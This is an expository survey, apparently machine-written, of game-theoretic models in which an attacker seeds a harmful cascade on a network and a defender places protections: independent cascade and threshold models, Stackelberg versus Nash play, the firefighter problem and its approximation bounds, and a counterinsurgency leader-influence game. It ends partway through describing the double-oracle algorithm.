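# Games between cascade seeders and network defenders

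## The players, the order of moves and the cascade

A seeder–defender game is a two-player game on a network. The attacker picks a few nodes from which something harmful begins to spread. The defender has a limited number of protections and places them to keep the spread small. The harmful thing can be a virus, a false story, malware or a series of equipment failures, and much of the mathematics is the same in each case.

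The subject grew partly out of marketing. The computer scientists Domingos and Richardson asked which customers a firm should win over first if it wants word of mouth to bring in others. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) turned this into the precise optimization problem of finding the starting set that triggers the largest cascade in a given network, within a given budget. A malicious party can solve the same problem. *Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) mentions malware and recruitment into gangs or terrorist groups, and adds a second player who can block part of the network first.

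### How a cascade runs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node might stand for a person, a computer or an electrical substation, and an edge for any contact through which trouble can spread between two nodes. The attacker has a budget of $k_A$ seeds, the nodes that it makes active (infected) at the start. The defender has a budget of $k_D$ protections. A protected node cannot be a seed or pass the cascade on, so protecting a node has the same effect on the spread as deleting it from the graph. In the basic models an active node stays active, and the cascade ends when no more nodes can become active.

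In the independent cascade model, each newly active node gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability attached to the edge between them, regardless of how earlier attempts turned out. Suppose two neighbours of an inactive node become active and each has a 10% chance of activating it. Both attempts fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the node becomes active with probability 0.19.

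In the linear threshold model, each neighbour of a node has a weight, and these weights add up to at most 1. The node becomes active once the total weight of its active neighbours reaches its threshold. Kempe and colleagues draw each threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, because nobody knows how persuadable each person is. If a node's active neighbours have weights 0.3 and 0.5, it becomes active with probability 0.8.

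Both processes involve chance, so researchers score a seed set $A$ by its expected spread, $\sigma(A)$, which is the average number of nodes active at the end, including the seeds. For independent cascades, we can flip the coin for every edge before the cascade starts and keep only the edges whose flips succeed. The nodes that end up active are exactly those that some seed can reach along the remaining edges. Kempe and colleagues proved that the linear threshold model can be described in a similar way, except that each node keeps at most one incoming edge and picks it with probability equal to its weight.

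The picture also shows why seeds have diminishing returns. A new seed adds only the nodes that earlier seeds could not reach, and fewer of these remain as the seed set grows. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular. $\sigma(A)$ is hard to compute exactly, so researchers usually estimate it by simulation. On a coauthorship network of 10,748 physicists, Kempe and colleagues ran the cascade 10,000 times for each seed set they evaluated.

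### What each side wants, and who goes first

Write $D$ for the set of protected nodes and $\sigma(A \mid D)$ for the expected spread from seeds $A$ once those protections are in place. In the basic game the attacker wants this number as large as possible and the defender wants it as small as possible. Whatever one gains the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum. If the defender moves first and the attacker sees the result, the defender has to solve

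$$\min_{|D|\le k_D}\ \max_{|A|\le k_A,\ A\cap D=\varnothing}\ \sigma(A \mid D).$$

For each placement $D$, the attacker's best response is the set of seeds that does the most damage given $D$. The defender chooses the placement for which that damage is smallest. This is a bilevel problem, one optimization problem with another inside it, so the defender must solve the attacker's problem to find the exact value of even a single placement.

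Operations researchers studied interdiction, which means spending a limited budget to damage or block parts of a network so that an opponent's best outcome gets worse, well before anyone applied it to rumours. The older studies dealt with things like drug shipments and nuclear smuggling. Tanınmış and Sinnl (2021), in *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games*, cover a wide class of problems in which one side removes items and the other then maximizes a submodular function over what is left. They list influence maximization, under both cascade models, among the functions that fit. However, removing a node in their formula only stops the attacker from choosing it as a seed. The function doesn't change, so the node can still relay a cascade that starts elsewhere, which makes this protection weaker than the kind defined above.

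In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) observes the commitment and responds. Here the defender is usually the leader. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower's strategy gives a best response to every commitment the leader might make, and the leader chooses the commitment that is best for it given those responses. If the follower has several equally good responses, a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium assumes it picks the one that is best for the leader, while a weak one assumes it picks the one that is worst for the leader.

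The leader can commit to one set of protections, which is a pure strategy, or to a probability distribution over sets from which one is drawn at random, which is a mixed strategy. Whether randomizing helps depends on what the attacker can find out.

### What the attacker can see

At one extreme, the attacker sees the exact protections. Jia and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who inspects the network after the defender has removed the blocked nodes. Randomizing is then useless to the defender, because the attacker sees the result before responding.

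An attacker may instead know only the probabilities of the defender's possible moves. Somebody who watches an airport for months learns how often the police staff each checkpoint, but not where they will be tomorrow. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) describe two working systems built on this assumption, one for checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and one for assigning air marshals to flights. Wang and Wang (2026) study the network version in *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints*, where the defender randomizes over sets of nodes and the attacker picks its targets knowing the probabilities. *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (2023) uses the same order of moves for an adversary choosing a path through a network, but doesn't assume that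 the adversary always chooses the best path.

Finally, the two sides may move simultaneously, meaning that neither knows the other's choice when making its own. A defender who secretly placed its protections last year is still playing a simultaneous game. Korzhyk and colleagues give the examples of undercover officers and of attackers who decide that surveillance costs too much. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's.

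A mixed strategy has to be a distribution over whole sets of nodes, because the chance that each node is protected doesn't determine whether a cascade reaches its target. This matters more for cascades than for airports. Suppose a seed can reach a target through either of two middle nodes, and spread is certain. One defender protects both middle nodes half the time and neither the other half. Another always protects exactly one of them, chosen by a coin toss. Each middle node has a 50% chance of protection under both plans, but the first plan saves the target half the time and the second never does.

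### Two stars

A small example shows the value of randomizing. The network consists of two separate stars, A and B, each with a hub joined to four leaves. The cascade is certain to spread along every edge. The defender has one protection and the attacker has one seed.

Suppose the defender protects the hub of star A and the attacker sees this. The attacker then seeds star B and infects all 5 of its nodes. Protecting the other hub or any leaf doesn't help, because one protection affects only one star and the attacker can seed the other. The defender therefore cannot keep the number of infected nodes below 5 against an attacker who sees the exact protections.

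The defender now tosses a fair coin to choose between the two hubs. The attacker knows about the coin but not how it lands. The table gives the number of infected nodes for each combination.

| Defender's choice | Seed hub A | Seed a leaf of A | Seed hub B | Seed a leaf of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect hub A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Protect hub B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss between the hubs (average) | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

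The worst case has dropped from 5 to 3, and the attacker's best seed is now a leaf. On an undefended star, the hub is at least as good a seed as any other, but here it is protected half the time, and seeding it then achieves nothing. A seeded leaf always counts as at least 1, even when the hub is protected and the infection cannot spread.

No randomization by the defender can bring the expected number of infections below 3 if the attacker picks one of the eight leaves uniformly at random. If the defender protects a hub, the seed is equally likely to land in that star, where it infects 1 node, or in the other star, where it infects 5, for an average of 3. If the defender protects a leaf, there is a 1/8 chance that this leaf is the seed (0 infected), a 3/8 chance that the seed is another leaf of the same star (4 infected) and a 1/2 chance that it is in the other star (5 infected), for an average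 of 4. The attacker can therefore guarantee an average of at least 3 without knowing the defender's plan. Since the defender can hold the average to 3, the value of the game is 3.

### Why hiding the odds gains nothing

The attacker's guarantee of 3 did not depend on seeing the coin. The same is true in every finite zero-sum game, and a game with finitely many nodes and fixed budgets is finite. Let $V$ be the lowest expected spread that the defender can secure by announcing a mixed strategy. If the defender plays that strategy without announcing it, the attacker can still do no better than $V$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the attacker also has a mixed strategy that yields at least $V$ against every defence. The game therefore has the same value whether the defender announces its odds or both players move simultaneously. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states that in a two-player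 zero-sum game, the best mixed strategies to commit to are exactly those that appear in a Nash equilibrium.

This is useful to a defender, who rarely knows how much an attacker has learned. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, discuss audits of the human feedback used to train AI models, where outsiders may work out part of the audit pattern. They treat the Stackelberg assumption as a conservative design principle, because a policy that holds up under partial leakage is likely to hold up in milder conditions too. In a zero-sum game, the defender loses nothing by being this cautious. However, the policy only protects against an attacker who learns the odds, not one who learns the result of the draw. If the attacker in the two-star game learns how the coin landed, the damage returns to 5.

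The result also depends heavily on the game being zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which it fails. The leader chooses a or b and the follower chooses c or d. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are (1, 1) for a against c, (3, 0) for a against d, (0, 0) for b against c and (2, 1) for b against d. In simultaneous play the leader always does better with a, so the follower answers with c and the leader gets 1. If the leader can publicly commit to a fair coin toss between a and b, the follower is indifferent between c and d, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower chooses d but only 0.5 if it chooses c.

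That last gap separates strong from weak equilibrium, and it is not peculiar to this example. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either pure, or mixed and unstable. A commitment is unstable if the follower has another, equally good reply that hurts the leader. The leader can usually get close to the optimistic payoff by changing its probabilities slightly, but it then relies on the follower never making small mistakes. This problem does not arise in zero-sum games, because two replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

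Real attackers may not be playing a zero-sum game, because they can also care about what an attack costs them or about its propaganda value. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the security games in actual use are not zero-sum. They show that in many such games the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use it whether or not the attacker observes it first. When the attacker can hit several targets at once, this is no longer true in a relatively large number of the games they tested. Their games contain no cascades, but an attacker with several seeds closely resembles an attacker with several targets. Anyone who models the two sides with separate goals therefore has to specify what the attacker can observe, because the defender's best strategy may depend on it.

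### How hard these games are to solve

Choosing the best seeds is NP-hard in both cascade models, even without a defender, because it includes other NP-hard problems as special cases. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem.

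For independent cascades, the special case is Set Cover, which asks whether some $k$ sets from a given list together contain every item. The network has a node for each set and each item, and an edge from each set to every item it contains. Activation spreads along these edges with probability 1, so $k$ seeds can activate all the items exactly when $k$ of the sets cover them.

Recent news has not changed this. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard logic problem, needs time exponential in the number of variables. The new algorithm beats that bound, but its running time still grows far faster than any fixed power of the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that it also brings no improvement for problems such as the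 travelling salesman, which grow too much when translated into 3-SAT. P versus NP, the question of whether NP-hard problems have fast methods at all, was still open in November (Fortnow, 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland*). Fortnow does not expect the new algorithm to help solve logic problems in practice.

Instead of searching for the perfect seed set, an attacker can choose seeds greedily, starting with the single best seed and then repeatedly adding the one that increases the spread most. Because expected spread is submodular, Kempe and colleagues showed that this method reaches at least about 63% of the best possible spread (a fraction $1 - 1/e$, less a small allowance for simulation error). On the physicists' network, under the linear threshold model, greedy seeding beat picking the best-connected people by about 18% and picking the most central people by over 40%. The best-connected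 people tend to know each other, so seeding all of them is partly wasteful. A defender who prepares only for an attack on the obvious hubs may therefore face a stronger attack than expected.

The greedy method guarantees only 63% of the optimum, so if the defender uses it to predict the damage under some placement, the true worst case could be up to 1/0.63, or nearly 1.6, times the prediction. This guarantee requires random thresholds. Kempe and colleagues show that if every node has the same known threshold, such as one half, no fast method can guarantee any worthwhile fraction of the optimum unless P equals NP.

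The defender's problem is also difficult. With 100 nodes and 5 protections there are about 75 million possible placements, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each. The double-oracle method avoids listing them all by building up a short list of useful strategies for each player. Wang and Wang instead replace the attacker's true payoff with an approximation that depends only on how often each node is protected. This lets them find, in polynomial time, a randomized defence whose worst case is at most twice the optimum. The approach works because their attacker scores only the edges that touch its successful targets, with no spread beyond them. When the model includes a full cascade and the answer must be exact, some versions of the defender's problem belong to complexity classes believed to be harder than NP.

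### Which rules vary

Published models share a graph, budgets and a cascade, but differ in much else. The defender may act before the cascade starts, while it is running, or both. It may protect nodes, cut edges or design the network from scratch. Protection may prevent infection entirely or only make it less likely. The attacker may have full information and choose optimally, choose at random, or make mistakes. Damage may be the number of infected nodes or, on a power grid, the amount of electricity not delivered.

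## The firefighter problem: blocking a fire that is already spreading

At a conference in Winnipeg in 1995, the mathematician Hartnell described a game in which the defender acts only after a fire has broken out at one node of a graph, the root. Each turn, the defender protects one node that is not burning, and then the fire spreads from every burning node to all its unprotected neighbours. Once a node is burning or protected, it stays that way. The game ends when the fire can no longer spread, and the defender tries to save as many nodes as possible. Many later versions let the defender protect several nodes per turn.

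The fire is a cascade with a single seed and certain spread along every edge. The attacker has already moved and the defender can see where, so only one player has any decisions left to make. The difficulty comes from timing. A defender who acts in advance can place the whole budget at once but has to guess where trouble will start. A firefighter knows where it started, but the protections arrive a few at a time and the fire advances in between. (Some models combine the two kinds of defence, as a later section describes.)

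A fire that is already spreading changes which nodes are worth protecting. Suppose the burning node has three neighbours, and from each of them three separate paths of ten nodes lead to a hospital, which the defender cannot protect directly. Before the fire starts to spread, the defender can save the hospital by protecting the three neighbours. With only one protection per turn, the defender cannot do this, because two of the neighbours burn in the first turn. The defender can instead protect one neighbour and then block the other six paths one at a time, well ahead of the fire. This takes seven protections, one per turn. Anshelevich, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2012) call such a barrier a "cut over time" in *Approximability of the Firefighter Problem*.

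### A tree on which greed fails

Much of the theory concerns trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. Only one route leads from the fire to each node of a tree, so protecting a node also saves everything beyond it. The defender never gains by protecting a node far ahead of the fire, because protecting an earlier node on the same route would save at least as much. An optimal plan can therefore always use turn $i$ to protect a node exactly $i$ steps from the root, where the fire starts.

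The obvious strategy is the greedy one, which in each turn protects the node with the largest subtree still available. Consider a burning root with two children. One child begins a path of 10 nodes. The other has 8 leaves, so its subtree has 9 nodes. The greedy strategy protects the start of the path, and the other child burns. In the second turn it can protect only one of the 8 leaves, so it saves 11 nodes in total.

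The better plan protects the child with the leaves first. The first node of the path burns, but in the second turn the defender protects the next one and saves the remaining 9, for a total of 18. Greedy does worse because it compares only subtree sizes, not how many nodes are lost by waiting a turn. Waiting loses one node on the path, but many more if the child with the leaves burns.

As the branches grow, the loss approaches one half. If the path has 1,001 nodes and the other branch has 1,000, greedy saves 1,002 and the best plan saves 2,000. Hartnell and Li proved that the loss never exceeds half on a tree. *Firefighting on Trees* (Coupechoux, Demange and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any sequence of firefighter numbers. The bound holds because the nodes that the best plan protects fall into two groups. If greedy has already saved a node, that node's subtree is part of greedy's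 total. If not, greedy could have protected the node in the same turn, and it chose a subtree at least as large. The subtrees in each group add up to no more than greedy's total, so the best plan saves at most twice as many nodes as greedy.

Another simple rule protects the node with the most neighbours. It finds the best plan in the small example, but it can do very badly on other trees. Duffy (2011), in *A collection of algorithmic and complexity results*, gives a family of trees on which the number of nodes the rule saves, as a share of the most that could be saved, tends to zero.

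### Why trees are already hard

Finbow, King, MacGillivray and Rizzi proved in 2007 that the problem is NP-complete even on trees in which no node has more than three neighbours. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check.

The problem becomes easy if the fire starts at a node with only two neighbours, still assuming that no node has more than three. As Duffy explains, the defender protects one neighbour and the fire spreads to the other, which has at most two neighbours that are not yet burning. The defender then protects one of those, and the process repeats. The fire therefore follows a single path that the defender chooses, so on a tree the task is to find the shortest route to a dead end. If the fire starts at a node with three neighbours, it spreads to two of them in the first turn, and one firefighter has to deal with two fronts.

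Chlebíková and Chopin (2013), in *The Firefighter Problem*, prove hardness by encoding a logic puzzle as a spreading fire. Each clause of the puzzle has three variables, exactly one of which must be true. In their tree, the fire moves along a spine and repeatedly reaches a pair of branches, one for setting a variable to true and the other for setting it to false. The defender can protect only one branch of each pair and must use its next turn to protect a guard node attached to the other. The guard node has so many leaves that the defender loses the game if it burns.

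By the end of the spine, the burning branches represent a choice of true or false for every variable. These branches lead to more guards, and their lengths make the threats from each clause arrive in the same turn. If a clause has two true variables, two guards are threatened at once and one of them burns. If it has none, at least one extra node burns and the total goes over the limit. The defender therefore succeeds exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Chlebíková and Chopin's trees have small pathwidth, meaning they are close to being paths, but some of their nodes have many neighbours. The problem has a fast algorithm when both the pathwidth and the number of neighbours per node are bounded.

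*Firefighting on Trees* (Cai, Verbin and Yang, 2008) gives an algorithm that solves the problem exactly on trees without checking every plan. On a tree with $n$ nodes, it takes time $2^{O(\sqrt{n}\log n)}$, which is much less than $2^n$ but more than any fixed power of $n$.

### Fractions of a firefighter

The main tool for approximate solutions is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Let $x_v$ be 1 if the defender protects node $v$ and 0 otherwise, let $w_v$ be the size of the subtree at $v$, and let $L_i$ be the set of nodes $i$ steps from the root. MacGillivray and Wang wrote the problem on trees as

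$$\max \sum_v w_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v\in L_i} x_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every } i\ge 1, \qquad \sum_{v \text{ on the path to } u} x_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every leaf } u,$$

with $x_v = 0$ at the root. The first constraint allows one protection per turn. The second stops the defender from counting the same saved nodes twice.

With values restricted to 0 and 1, this is as hard as the original problem. If $x_v$ can be any number between 0 and 1, a computer can solve it quickly, but the solution may assign half a firefighter to one node and a third of one to another. Cai and colleagues analysed a way of turning such a solution into a real plan. In each turn, the method picks one node at random, using the fractions as probabilities. It wastes a firefighter when it picks both a node and one of that node's ancestors, because protecting the ancestor already saves the node.

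In the worst case, the fractional plan saves a node by placing $1/k$ of a firefighter on each of the $k$ nodes leading to it. The random plan protects none of them with probability $(1-1/k)^k$, which is always below $1/e$. Every node therefore keeps at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of its protection under the fractional plan, so the expected number of saved nodes is at least 63% of the best possible. The greedy seeding guarantee in the previous section has the same constant because, on a tree, the number of saved nodes is also a submodular function of the protected ones.

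For years nobody could improve on 63% for trees in general, partly because of the linear program. Its integrality gap is the worst ratio between the best real plan and the best fractional plan. If we prove an algorithm's guarantee by comparing its plan with the fractional one, the guarantee cannot exceed this ratio.

A small tree shows how a gap arises. The root has children A and B. A has two children with 200 leaves each. B has four arms, each ending in a node with 100 leaves. That end node is 3 steps from the root on two arms and 4 steps on the other two. A fractional plan puts half a firefighter on each of A and B, then half on each of A's children, then half on the end node of each arm. It saves all 800 leaves and never uses more than one firefighter per turn. A defender limited to whole firefighters who protects A first can then block only three of B's arms and save one leaf on the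 fourth, which saves 701 leaves in total. Protecting B first saves only 601.

Chalermsook and Vaz (2016), in *New Integrality Gap Results for the Firefighters Problem on Trees*, nest structures of this kind in $k$ stages. The fractional plan saves every leaf, while any real plan loses almost a fraction $1-1/k$ of the threatened leaves at each stage and ends up saving about $1-(1-1/k)^k$ of them, which approaches $1-1/e$ as $k$ grows. Therefore, no way of rounding this program can guarantee more than about 63%. They also found evidence that some extra constraints suggested by Hartke make the program stronger, but even then the gap can be as bad as 5/6.

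The weakness was in the linear program rather than the problem itself. In *Firefighting on Trees Beyond Integrality Gaps*, Adjiashvili, Baggio and Zenklusen (2016) gave a polynomial-time approximation scheme: for any fixed $\varepsilon$, a polynomial-time algorithm saves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the best possible number. They first compress the tree to a depth that grows only with the logarithm of its size, by postponing some protections at a small loss. They then try a limited number of possibilities for part of a good solution, adding each to the linear program as constraints, which shrinks the gap to $1-\varepsilon$. Unless P = NP, the running time cannot also be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, so high accuracy still requires long running times.

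### Cycles, and protection that spreads

None of this carries over to general graphs. When the fire can reach a region by two routes, blocking one may save only the protected node, while blocking both saves the whole region. The second protection is then worth more than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

Anshelevich and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best one, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. This rules out practically every useful guarantee, since protecting any one node already achieves a factor of $n$. They start from the fact that it is NP-hard to decide whether a particular node $t$ can survive if the defender may not protect it directly. They then replace $t$ with a very large number of copies, each with the same neighbours as $t$. If $t$ can survive, the same plan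 saves all the copies. If it cannot, the fire reaches the copies within as many turns as the original graph has nodes, and the defender saves at most twice that number of nodes. An algorithm with even a very weak guarantee could therefore determine whether $t$ can survive.

The picture changes if protection is itself contagious. Anshelevich and colleagues have in mind a true idea that counters a harmful one, or a vaccine made from a weakened virus that passes between hosts. Suppose the infection starts at $s$, and write $d(u,v)$ for the number of steps between two nodes. Vaccinating node $u$ in turn $\tau$ saves node $v$ if the vaccine gets there in time, that is, if

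$$\tau + d(u,v) \le d(s,v).$$

Each vaccination now saves a fixed set of nodes regardless of what else the defender does, and the total number saved is the size of the union of these sets. Vaccinations therefore have diminishing returns again, which restores the $1-1/e$ guarantee, this time on every graph. Anshelevich and colleagues also show that no better constant is achievable on general graphs under standard assumptions. On trees, contagious protection makes no difference, because a protected node already saves everything beyond it.

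The result depends on the vaccine spreading as fast as the infection. Anshelevich and colleagues point out that a real vaccine may spread, but more slowly than the infection, and that their lemmas fail in that case. This matters particularly for rumours, because the guarantee does not cover a correction that travels more slowly than the false story.

Enright, Huggan and colleagues (2026) adapt this model in *The Infectious Vaccination Problem*, motivated by research on spreadable rabies vaccines for bats. In each turn, the vaccine spreads first, then the defender inoculates up to $b$ nodes, and then the contagion spreads. They find the best plan in linear time on interval graphs, where each node is a stretch of a line and overlapping stretches are neighbours. On such a graph, the contagion can escape only to the left or right, and the defender can stop it within three turns.

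Their results on infinite grids show how much it helps if protection spreads. On the square grid, one firefighter per turn can never contain a fire, although two can do it in fewer than 8 turns. With a spreading vaccine, one inoculation per turn contains the outbreak on a grid of any dimension $n$ within $n^2+1$ turns, which is 5 turns on the square grid. There, the defender inoculates one point in each of the four directions, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the outbreak, and the vaccine spreads to close the gaps between them.

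### The fewest firefighters that suffice

In resource minimization for fire containment, the defender has a list of nodes that must not burn and wants to know how many firefighters per turn this requires. On trees, researchers usually require all the leaves to survive, which covers the general case. Deciding whether one firefighter per turn is enough or two are needed is NP-hard even on trees with at most three neighbours per node. An algorithm that always stayed below twice the optimum would settle that question, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 unless P = NP.

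Chalermsook and Chuzhoy came within a factor of order $\log^* n$ of the optimum, where $\log^* n$ is the number of times one must take the logarithm of $n$ to reach 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, this is only 5 even for $n = 2^{65536}$, so replacing it with a constant mattered more in theory than in practice. Adjiashvili and colleagues did so with a factor of 12, which Rahgoshay and Salavatipour later reduced to a little over 5, not counting the rounding up to a whole number of firefighters.

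Blauth, Nöbel and Zenklusen (2025), in *Toward Optimal Approximations for Resource-Minimization for Fire Containment on Trees*, achieved an approximation factor of 2. They work with a version of the problem in which unused fractions of a firefighter carry over, so a budget of 1.5 per turn allows one protection in the first turn and two in the second. For this version they get within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Rounding up gives a real plan with at most $\lceil(1+\varepsilon)B\rceil$ firefighters per turn, where $B$ is the smallest number that works. The factor is as large as 2 only when $B$ is small. If $B$ is 1, the plan may use 2 firefighters per turn, but if $B$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, it uses at most 101.

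On general graphs, the known guarantee is much weaker. Anshelevich and colleagues show that a defender who cuts off the fire completely in the first turn, using as few nodes as possible, needs at most $2\sqrt{n}$ times the best per-turn budget.

### When the next firefighter may not come

Coupechoux and colleagues introduced an online version of the problem, in which the defender knows the graph and the origin of the fire but learns the number of firefighters only as each turn begins. Greedy's choice in the 10-node path example looks sensible in this version, because if no second firefighter arrives, protecting the path saves 10 nodes and protecting the other child saves 9. On trees, greedy still saves at least half as much as a defender with perfect foresight, and no deterministic online algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general.

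This guarantee no longer holds once the graph can contain a cycle. Hugen, Krekelberg and Liu (2025) prove this in *Online Firefighting on Cactus Graphs* with a graph in which a cycle and a tail meet at the burning node. Suppose the tail has 10 further nodes and the cycle has 111. One firefighter arrives. If the defender uses it on the cycle and no more come, the fire goes round the other way and the defender saves 1 node instead of the 10 on the tail. If the defender protects the tail, a second firefighter arrives and then no more. The defender then saves at most 11 nodes, while two protections on the cycle would have saved 110. In both cases the defender does worse by a factor of ten than it could have with foresight, and this factor grows like $\sqrt{n}$ for larger graphs of this shape.

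More cycles do not make the problem much harder, provided that no two share an edge. For these graphs, called cactus graphs, Hugen and colleagues give an algorithm that stays within a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$. The factor drops to 3 if firefighters always arrive in even numbers. Stopping a fire from spreading around a cycle takes two protections, so a defender who has only one has to hope that another arrives. This suggests that a reliable supply of protections can matter as much as their total number.

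### The surviving rate

The results above take the origin of the fire as given. To describe how vulnerable a whole network is, researchers average over all possible origins. Let $\mathrm{sn}_k(G,v)$ be the largest number of nodes that $k$ firefighters per turn can save when the fire starts at $v$. The surviving rate of a graph $G$ with $n$ nodes is

$$\rho_k(G) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{v}\mathrm{sn}_k(G,v),$$

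the expected share of nodes saved if the fire starts at a random node. With one firefighter it is $1/n$ for a graph in which all nodes are neighbours, since everything except one protected node burns in the first turn. For a path it is $1 - 2/n + 2/n^2$, and for large trees in general it is close to 1.

The average number of neighbours per node matters most. Prałat (2012), in *Sparse Graphs Are Not Flammable*, reports an exact threshold of 30/11, about 2.73, for one firefighter. If the average is below this by a fixed $\varepsilon$, the surviving rate is at least $\varepsilon/30$ however large the graph. At the threshold, there are graphs whose surviving rate tends to zero as the graphs grow. For $k \ge 2$ firefighters, Prałat proves a threshold of $k+2-\frac{1}{k+2}$, which is 3.75 for two and 4.8 for three.

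The proof for several firefighters shows that a sparse graph must contain many nodes where a fire is easy to stop, for example because the defender can protect all of a node's neighbours at once. But the guaranteed share is small, about 0.4% with one firefighter and an average of 2.6 neighbours. Prałat did not aim to optimise this constant and says that more careful calculation would easily improve it.

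Planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing edges, need a different argument because their nodes can average almost 6 neighbours. One firefighter per turn is not enough to guarantee saving a fixed share of the graph. If two hubs are each joined to the same $n$ other nodes, one can save only 2 nodes wherever the fire starts. Esperet, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2011), in *Fire Containment in Planar Graphs*, showed that four firefighters per turn are always enough, and that two are enough if the graph has no triangles.

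Gordinowicz (2013), in *Planar Graph Is on Fire*, improved this to three firefighters in the first turn and two in each later turn, which save more than 2/21 of the nodes on average. The proof uses a separator theorem to find a cycle with fewer than two thirds of the nodes inside it and fewer than two thirds outside. The cycle has at most two nodes at any given distance from the fire, so two firefighters per turn can protect all of it before the fire arrives. The extra firefighter in the first turn helps when the fire starts on the cycle and threatens both sides. Gordinowicz left open whether two per turn are always enough. *The 2-surviving rate of planar graphs with average degree lower than 4½* (2016) shows that they are for planar graphs whose nodes have fewer than 4.5 neighbours on average.

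A network with a high surviving rate can still lose most of its nodes when an attacker chooses where the fire starts. In a star of 100 nodes, a fire that starts at a leaf burns only that leaf, because the defender protects the hub at once. The surviving rate, which is an average over all starting nodes, is therefore about 98%. But an attacker who starts the fire at the hub burns 99 of the 100 nodes. A later section examines this difference between random and chosen starting points.

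## A contest for local leaders in Afghanistan: solving the game with a double oracle

In a counterinsurgency, government forces and insurgents compete for the support of a population, and neither side knows whom the other will approach next. *Security Games for Controlling Contagion* (Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe, 2012) models this contest as a cascade game. The nodes are village and district leaders, and an edge joins two leaders who influence each other. Each side can visit only a few leaders, for example to offer security or medical supplies, and hopes that those leaders will win over others.

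In *Game-Theoretic Target Selection in Contagion-Based Domains*, a longer version of the paper, Tsai, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) cite a master's thesis by Hung that modelled the leaders of one Afghan district as a network of 73 nodes. A battalion covers four to seven districts, so 5 to 30 teams have to deal with 300 to 500 leaders.

### Two influences on one network

The attacker (the insurgents) chooses $k_A$ nodes and the defender chooses $k_D$ nodes, neither knowing the other's choice. The defender's nodes block the attacker and also start a second cascade, much like the spreading vaccine in the firefighter problem. Both influences follow the independent cascade model with the same edge probabilities, and leaders never change sides. If both influences reach an undecided leader in the same step, or both sides choose the same leader at the start, a fair coin flip decides which side wins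 that leader.

The attacker's payoff is $\sigma(A \mid D)$, the expected number of leaders who end up on its side when the attacker starts from the set $A$ and the defender starts from $D$. The defender's payoff is the negative of this number, so the defender values a leader who stays undecided as much as one who joins its side.

The teams go out every day, week or month, and insurgents could exploit a fixed schedule. Tsai and colleagues point out that insurgents could also ambush teams whose movements they can predict, although the payoffs do not include this. Earlier models of the same contest produced only pure strategies or had an adversary who does not react. Tsai and colleagues instead look for a mixed strategy, from which the defender can draw a new set of leaders for each round of visits.

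### Why nobody can write out the payoff table

In principle, a linear program solves the game. Let $p_D$ be the probability that the defender chooses the set $D$. The best mixed strategy solves

$$\min z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_D p_D\,\sigma(A\mid D)\le z \ \text{ for every } A, \qquad \sum_D p_D = 1, \qquad p_D\ge 0,$$

where $z$ is the expected number of leaders lost to the worst attack. The program needs the value of $\sigma(A\mid D)$ for every pair of sets. With 1,000 nodes and 50 sources per side, each player has about $10^{85}$ possible sets, so the payoff table would have about $10^{170}$ entries.

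Even a single entry is hard to compute exactly. With only one cascade, the chance that a seed reaches a given node is the total probability of all the coin-flip outcomes that leave a path from the seed to the node. Computing this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as telling whether any exist, so a #P-hard problem is also NP-hard. The contest includes the single-cascade case, so it is no easier.

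Tsai and colleagues therefore estimate each entry by averaging 20,000 runs of the cascade. This is slow even for tiny networks. With 12 nodes and three sources per side, each player has 220 possible sets, so there are 48,400 pairs and almost a billion cascades to simulate.

### The double-oracle method

Most entries in the table don't matter, because most sets of nodes are poor choices. The double-oracle method looks for the useful ones as it goes along. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places hidden cameras. An oracle here is a subroutine that computes one player's best response to a given mixed strategy of the other. The method works as follows:

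1. Give each player a short list of pure strategies. One each is enough.
2. Solve the small game in which the players can use only the strategies on their lists. This gives a mixed strategy for each player.
3. Compute each player's best response to the other's mixed strategy, searching all possible sets and not only the listed ones.
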